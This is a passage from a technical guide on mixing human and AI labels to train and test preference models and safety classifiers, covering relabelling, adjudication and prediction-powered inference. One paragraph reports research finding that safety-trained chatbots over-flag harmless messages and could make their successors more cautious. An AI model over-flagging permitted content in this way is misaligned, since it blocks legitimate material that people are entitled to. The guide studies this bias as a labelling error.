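These figures are biased towards the combined methods because the gold labels came from people using AI tools. A person who disagrees with a gold label is not necessarily wrong, particularly on subjective questions.

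Selecting comparisons improved the preference model more than adding unfiltered ones. In an early version of the data, adding 12 million unfiltered comparisons barely improved the model, while 290,000 selected ones were enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion. The final 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8 on seven tests, compared with 73.8 for the earlier model. Adding discarded comparisons with their labels reversed raised the average to 88.6.

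The annotators discarded comparisons when they could not decide which answer was better, so the data favour clear preferences and may leave out minority ones. Liu and colleagues never got satisfactory results from fully automatic curation. Many of their AI labellers are much weaker than current models, so human curation may add less today.

### When mixing the two sources makes things worse

Human and AI data do not always complement each other. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared the two at equal cost. They estimated that a human comparison cost $1.30. For a synthetic comparison, AI models wrote the conversation and two answers, then chose the better answer. This cost about 1 cent for general helpfulness and 2 cents for summaries. They trained three open chatbots on each kind of data and had an AI judge compare the chatbots' answers with reference answers.

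At every budget from $100 to $1,000, the synthetic data did at least as well as the human data on helpfulness. A hundred dollars buys only 76 human comparisons. With $13,000, human data beat the best synthetic result on helpfulness for two of the three chatbots, but it didn't beat the best synthetic result on summaries for any of them.

They then divided $13,000 between the two sources, spending 95% to 99% of it on human data. On average, none of the mixtures beat the better single source. For one model, Llama-3.1-8B, the mixtures won 52% to 56% of the comparisons on summaries, while human data alone won 59% and synthetic data alone 72%.

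The difference in price makes such mixtures hard to control. If 95% of the budget went to human comparisons, the helpfulness data would contain 9,500 of them and about 64,000 synthetic ones. Even at 99%, synthetic comparisons would outnumber human ones by about 1.3 to 1.

This result is compatible with the gains from RLTHF and Skywork, which used human labels to find or prevent mistakes in the AI labels. Banerjee and colleagues combined two separate data sets and did not use the human labels to correct the synthetic set. The two sets also contained different conversations and answers, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of AI labels from that of AI-written text.

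### Relabelling data for a safety classifier

Safety classifiers often start from public data sets with poor labels. *Protect* (Avinash, Pareek and Hada, 2025) describes a commercial classifier that checks a chatbot's inputs and outputs for toxicity, sexism, privacy violations and prompt injection, which is text that tries to override the chatbot's instructions. Many of the original labels on the text and images collected for the classifier reflected keywords rather than context.

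Gemini 2.5 Pro, the "teacher", read every item, reasoned about it and proposed a label. The researchers reviewed samples of the changes over several rounds before settling on their rules. The teacher could change text labels in either direction, but for images it could only add a "harmful" label, not remove one. An image was therefore labelled harmful if either the old label or the teacher's was "harmful", which is an any-flag rule.

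| | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 48,218 | 17,004 |
| Labels changed | 20.9% | 20.3% |
| Harmless to harmful | 341 | 1,353 |
| Harmful to harmless | 9,738 | 2,104 |

The last figure for images conflicts with the rule that every harmful image keeps its label. The table may count what the teacher proposed rather than what the researchers accepted, in which case only 8% of the image labels changed.

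For text, nearly 97% of the changes removed a "harmful" label. If the published class totals describe the final data, the teacher's changes cut the share of harmful text from 63% to 44%. Under the any-flag rule, it would have been 64%. LionGuard's developers dropped items their AI labellers disagreed on, whereas here one model could override the original label.

If more than 3.5% of the 9,738 removals were mistakes, the relabelling created more missed harmful texts than it fixed, even if all 341 added labels are correct. The paper reports no error rate for the removals, but reviewing a few hundred of them would provide an estimate.

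The finished classifier's F1 score for harmful text was 96.6 on prompt injection, against 79.6 for GPT-4.1, and 74.7 on privacy, against 66.1. GPT-4.1 was slightly ahead on toxicity. But these are the vendor's own results, and the item counts show that the teacher, Gemini, also relabelled the test data. The scores therefore partly measure how well the classifier imitates Gemini. Avinash and colleagues did not train a version on the original labels, so the effect of relabelling on the classifier is unknown.

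Several AI labellers can vote instead. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Horych (2025) in which three LLMs produced 48,330 labels for media bias by majority vote. Classifiers trained on these labels performed nearly as well as or better than those trained on expert labels. They also outperformed the LLMs that had labelled the data, which can happen when enough of the labellers' mistakes are random.

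### When the labeller and the trained model are related

Developers often label data with a model from the same family as the one they are training. Bai and colleagues used their own pretrained models for both jobs, and Protect's classifier is a version of Gemma, which comes from the same company as Gemini. Related models may share blind spots, so the trained model could easily adopt its labeller's mistakes and repeat them when it labels data itself.

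In the running example, a labelling error can grow. Suppose the model labeller wrongly flags 55% of harmless posts about border control. A classifier that cannot tell these posts apart learns a probability of 55% and, at a 50% cutoff, flags them all. If the developer uses that classifier to label the next data set, every such post gets a "harmful" label, and the new labels don't show that the first labeller flagged only some of these posts. Passing on soft labels would preserve the 55%, but only expert labels could correct it.

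How developers tune a model also affects which mistakes it makes. Kath and colleagues cite 2025 research, by a different Zhang from the one discussed earlier, on LLMs that label abusive messages. Models tuned only to follow instructions flagged too few messages. Models tuned on human preferences, such as GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2-Chat, flagged too many, which the researchers attributed to safety training that favours caution. Each bias ran in the same direction across several data sets and prompts. A cautious chatbot that labels data for its successor could therefore make the successor even more cautious, even if nobody chose a conservative merging rule.

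The closest experimental evidence comes from Burns and colleagues, who found that a student model largely overcame random mistakes in its labels but reproduced the mistakes of a labeller that used some of the student's own features. This supports the idea that a model copies mistakes more easily when they fit what it already represents, although the labeller was artificial.

Recycling labels without new human input has also done little to improve them. When Xu and colleagues ran RLTHF with no human labels, the mistakes did not grow, but five rounds raised the preference model's accuracy on conversations only from 75.0% to 75.7%. With targeted human labels, it reached 87.7%. This test examines the feedback loop rather than shared ancestry, because GPT-4o and the preference model were not chosen to be related.

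Choosing an unrelated labeller may help only a little. In Kohli's panels, errors were almost as strongly correlated between models from different developers as between models from the same one. Banerjee and colleagues' results hint at the same conclusion. They generated synthetic answers with a version of Llama-3.1-8B and used a Qwen model to choose between them, yet synthetic data compared most favourably with human data on helpfulness for Olmo, the one chatbot built on neither family. But they measured only overall quality, not inherited mistakes.

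None of these projects varied the relationship between labeller and student while holding everything else fixed. A direct test would be to train the same model separately on labels from two equally accurate labellers, one related to it and one not, and count how many of each labeller's mistakes it repeats on expert-labelled items.

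## Testing a classifier when the reference labels are uncertain

Developers test a classifier by comparing its output with reference labels, usually from an expert. If a reference label is wrong, a classifier that sorts the item correctly gets a lower score. When harmful items are rare, a few wrong reference labels can change the scores considerably.

Precision is the share of items the classifier flags that have a "harmful" reference label. Recall is the share of items with a "harmful" reference label that the classifier flags, so it equals sensitivity only if the reference labels are correct. The table shows how a perfect classifier, which flags exactly the 500 harmful items in the running example, would score against different reference labels.

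| Reference labels | Items labelled harmful | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 640 | 90% | 70% |
| Majority vote | 539 | 93% | 86% |
| Any-flag | 2,038 | 99.6% | 24% |
| Unanimity | 288 | 57% | 99.7% |

The expert missed 50 harmful items, so 50 of the classifier's 500 flags are counted as mistakes even though they are correct. The expert also flagged 190 harmless items, which count as misses when the classifier correctly passes them. If half of the items were harmful and the expert erred at the same rates, recall against the expert's labels would be 98%.

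Any-flag labels can reverse a comparison between two classifiers. A classifier that reproduced the any-flag rule exactly would score 100% on both measures, so a developer who relied on these scores would choose it over the perfect classifier, even though three-quarters of its flags would be wrong.

Cautious labels do less damage in training than in testing because the developer can move the cutoff after training. In a test, every wrong label counts in full, and the classifier can raise its recall only by flagging harmless items. A developer who wants a cautious test should therefore make the reference labels as accurate as possible and weight each miss as heavily as, say, ten false flags. The test items must also be separate from the clean validation labels used to choose training settings and from any expert labels used to choose weak labellers.

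### Sending disagreements to a reviewer

Adjudication is a common way to improve test labels. Two people or models label every item independently, and a more trusted reviewer decides the label when they disagree.

Suppose the contractor and the model labeller label all 10,000 items, and the expert reviews only the items on which they disagree, about 1,490 or 15% of the data. The final labels are the same as a majority vote of all three, because the expert's vote matters only when the other two differ. These labels contain about 109 errors, compared with 240 if the expert had labelled everything alone.

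| Source of the remaining errors | Harmful, missed | Harmless, flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Both labellers agreed on the wrong label | 19 | 48 |
| They disagreed and the expert chose wrongly | 16 | 27 |

A perfect reviewer would remove the errors in the second row but never see those in the first. If the two labellers made the same mistakes more often than chance would predict, the first row would contain more errors and the reviewer would have less to do. If the labellers were identical, they would never disagree, and adjudication would correct nothing.

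More accurate first labels reduce both kinds of error. Two experts with independent errors would disagree on about 460 items and agree on the wrong label for only nine. But this requires 20,000 expert labels, so developers usually reserve such careful labelling for a small test set.

Reviewing a random sample of the items on which the contractor and the model labeller agree could reveal shared errors, but only if the reviewer is more accurate than the agreed labels. Those labels are wrong on 0.8% of the agreed items, while the expert is wrong on 2.4% of all items. In a random 5% of the agreed items, the expert would correct about three labels and wrongly reverse about ten. A panel of specialists would be better for this check.

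### Correcting AI labels with an expert sample

Sometimes a developer needs an accurate estimate of a rate, such as the share of posts that are harmful, rather than a correct label for each item. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that estimates the rate from many AI labels, then corrects the estimate using a random sample with both AI and expert labels.

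Let f be an item's AI label and Y its expert label, each 1 for "harmful" and 0 for "harmless". N items have only an AI label, and a random sample of n items has both. The estimate is

θ̂ = (average of f over the N items) − (average of f − Y over the n items)

The two averages come from separate items, so their variances add:

variance = σ²(f − Y) ÷ n + σ²(f) ÷ N

Here σ² is the variance of the quantity in brackets across items. A 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of this variance.

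In the running example, the model labeller flags 13.75% of items. In a typical random sample of 500, it flags 69 and the expert flags 32, a difference of about 7.35 percentage points. Subtracting this from 13.75% gives 6.4%, the rate at which the expert flags items. The true rate is 5%, and the remaining 1.4 points come from the expert's mistakes. More labels from the same expert would narrow the interval around 6.4% without moving it towards 5%.

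The same method can estimate a classifier's error rate, with f set to 1 when the classifier disagrees with the AI label and Y set to 1 when it disagrees with the expert. A perfect classifier has a true error rate of zero, but it disagrees with the AI label on 10.25% of items and with the expert on 2.4%. The correction therefore lowers its estimated error rate from 10.25% to 2.4%.

The correction works for AI labels of any quality, but poor labels can make the estimate less precise than one based on the expert labels alone. The table shows the margins of error with 500 expert labels and 9,500 other items.

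| Method | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | 6.4% ± 2.1 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 6.4% ± 3.1 points |
| The same, with the AI labels given less weight | 6.4% ± 2.0 points |

The basic correction gives a wider margin of error than the expert labels alone because the AI and the expert disagree on 12% of items, while the expert flags only 6.4%. The variance of f − Y, the AI's label minus the expert's, is therefore about 0.116, almost twice the 0.060 for Y alone. If the AI's false-positive rate were 1% instead of 10%, the margin would be ±1.8 points, narrower than with the expert labels alone.

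The last row of the table multiplies every f by a weight, λ. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, and that a suitable λ makes it at least as precise as the expert labels alone. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the best weight, which is

λ = N ÷ (N + n) × covariance of f and Y ÷ variance of f

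The weight is about 0.25 in the example. With that weight, 500 expert labels combined with the AI labels are as informative as about 575 expert labels alone, so this AI labeller saves only a little expert time.

The developer could instead estimate the AI's sensitivity and false-positive rate from the expert sample and rearrange the learned-probability formula from the section on training. This also gives 6.4% on average, but Chen and colleagues prove that its variance is larger than even that of the basic correction, about three times as large in the running example.

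A developer can also calculate in advance how many expert labels to buy. A margin of ±1 point requires about 2,300 expert labels without AI labels, or just under 2,000 with a very large pool of AI labels and the best weight. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and software for this kind of planning.

### Correcting the expert sample too

Prediction-powered inference treats the sampled labels as correct. In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, Chew and Williams (2026) examine the effect of errors in those labels. They simulated 50,000 items with AI scores, had two imperfect coders label a random tenth, and gave some of those items an adjudicated label, which they treated as correct. They wanted to estimate how strongly one characteristic of an item predicts its true label, and the correct value was 1.

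Treating the AI scores, one coder's labels or the coders' combined labels as correct produced estimates that were too low by 0.41 to 0.85. Their 95% confidence intervals never contained the true value. Combining the coders' labels did not solve the problem because both coders tended to mislabel the same hard items.

Chew and Williams propose making two corrections:

1. Use the adjudicated items to learn how the AI score and the two coders' labels relate to the final label, and correct the coders' labels accordingly.
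2. Use the corrected labels to correct the AI scores on the full data set.

The intervals then contained the right answer about 95% of the time. Using only the adjudicated labels was equally reliable but less precise. Compared with that approach, the two corrections reduced the typical error by 17% and 10% in the two easier simulations and by about 1% in the hardest, where the coders' labels contained little useful information.

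The method requires every labelled item to have a known chance of adjudication, including items on which the coders agree. An adjudicated item that had a 5% chance of selection counts 20 times, because it also represents similar items that nobody adjudicated. Chew and Williams suggest adjudicating 10% to 25% of the human-labelled items and giving disagreements a higher chance. If agreed items have no chance of adjudication, the correction cannot account for errors that both coders share. The correction also cannot remove the adjudicator's bias.

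### Keeping the AI labeller's probabilities

In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) tested whether keeping an LLM's probabilities, instead of only its hard labels, improves corrected estimates. They used three data sets, which covered opinion in news sentences, hate speech, and types of protest event. GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B each labelled all three. Wang and Li then estimated differences between groups, such as how much more common hate speech was on Twitter than on Reddit.

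Each hard label was the most likely category from the same set of probabilities, so the comparison isolates the value of the information that hard labels discard. Probabilities gave more accurate estimates than hard labels in all nine combinations of model and data set with human correction, but in only five without it.

The table shows the typical error, in percentage points, for two of the data sets. "Direct" correction is the basic form of prediction-powered inference. "Learned" correction first fits a model on the human-labelled sample to predict the human label from the AI output and other known facts about the item.

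| Data set and model | Direct, hard labels | Direct, probabilities | Learned, hard labels | Learned, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, GPT-5.6 Luna | 5.99 | 5.78 | 4.86 | 4.81 |
| Hate speech, Sonnet 5 | 5.67 | 4.84 | 4.81 | 4.66 |
| Hate speech, Qwen3-32B | 6.25 | 5.62 | 4.81 | 4.78 |
| Protest events, GPT-5.6 Luna | 5.21 | 4.40 | 4.26 | 4.12 |
| Protest events, Sonnet 5 | 5.34 | 4.38 | 4.26 | 4.09 |
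| Protest events, Qwen3-32B | 5.40 | 4.53 | 4.40 | 4.30 |

Human labels alone had an error of 5.23 for hate speech and 5.19 for protest events. Direct correction with hard labels had a larger error than human labels alone in all six rows, as in the running example. Across all three data sets, switching from hard labels to probabilities reduced the error by 3.4% to 20.8% with direct correction and by 0.6% to 4.1% with learned correction. Choosing a better correction method therefore often reduced the error more than keeping the probabilities did, but keeping them requires no extra human labelling.

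Using probabilities instead of hard labels modestly reduced the number of human labels needed. With learned correction and small budgets, probabilities matched the accuracy of hard labels using 6% to 12% fewer human labels on news sentences and 7% to 11% fewer on protest events. For hate speech, the saving with 150 labelled comments ranged from almost nothing to 6%.

For protest events, the uncorrected estimates had smaller errors (3.41 to 4.06) than any corrected ones. The AI labels were only slightly biased, and correcting them with 450 human labels increased the error from noise more than it reduced the error from bias. But a developer cannot know that the bias is small without human labels, and on the news sentences, direct correction reduced the error of Qwen's probabilities from 16.8 to 9.8. Wang and Li also point out that correction cannot remove systematic errors in the human reference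 labels.

### When developers dispute the reference labels

Published test sets contain questionable labels too. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) describe a small safety classifier that averaged an F1 score of 87.7 on five sets of prompts. They examined some of its apparent mistakes and concluded that a substantial share came from ambiguous or arguably incorrect reference labels.

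Some of their examples are convincing, such as a request to find a hit man that was labelled safe and a question about how to "wipe out the competition" that was labelled unsafe in the reference data. Other disputes come from missing context. The fragment "Yes, that is the one" was labelled unsafe because someone judged the whole conversation, while the classifier saw only those words. Accounts of accidents and past self-harm are harder to settle because whether they count as unsafe depends on the policy.

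This interpretation of the classifier's errors is the developers' own, and they don't report how many labels were disputed. They also reviewed only the items on which the classifier and the reference disagreed. Such a review can remove apparent errors from the classifier's score but can't add any, because when the classifier and the reference make the same mistake, it counts as a correct answer and nobody checks it. A fairer review would hide the classifier's answers from the reviewers and include a random sample of items on which the classifier and the reference agreed.

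In *Auto-Features*, Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find a car's features in sales adverts, a task far removed from safety. They checked 60 disagreements between the model and human labels, and traced about a third to mistakes in the human labels. They did not check cases where the model and the human labels agreed. The model scored 68.4% on adverts labelled by the AI that had produced its training labels, and 55.2% on adverts labelled by people. The adverts also differed, so the gap does not measure the effect of the labels alone, but a high score against the AI that supplied the training labels is weak evidence of accuracy.

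Even careful adjudication may not settle every item. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026) notes that prediction-powered methods assume an expert who reads a text can assign its true label. If a sarcastic comment has two plausible readings, a developer could report the classifier's score under each reading or test ambiguous items separately.

### How many labels it takes to rule out rare misses

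A safety team may want evidence that its classifier misses fewer than 1% of harmful items. Suppose it tests the classifier on n randomly chosen harmful items and finds no misses. If the true miss rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that the test leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 3 ÷ p

This is known as the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For a limit of 1%, the team needs 3 ÷ 0.01 = 300 harmful items and no misses. Supporting the same limit takes about 473 items if the classifier misses one, and about 628 if it misses two. By the same reasoning, Redwood's result of 2 misses in 2,447 injurious examples supports a limit of about 0.26%, about three times the observed rate.

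The 300 items must all be harmful. In the running example, only one item in 20 is harmful, so finding 300 by random sampling means labelling about 6,000 items. The labels also have to be very accurate. If one of the 300 items is harmless, a perfect classifier will label it harmless and appear to have missed a harmful item.

Reviewing only items that at least one labeller has flagged takes much less work. About a quarter of these are harmful, so a panel would find 300 harmful items after checking roughly 1,230. But the test set would leave out every harmful item that all three labellers missed, and a classifier trained on their labels is likely to miss those items too.

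The panel could also check a random sample of the 7,962 items that nobody flagged. If it reviewed 300 and found nothing harmful, the rate of harmful items among them could still be as high as 1% by the rule of three, or about 80 of the 7,962. Since 498 harmful items were flagged, the labellers could have missed up to 80 of 578, or 14%. To lower the limit from 80 items to five, the panel would have to review more than 3,000 unflagged items and find nothing harmful.
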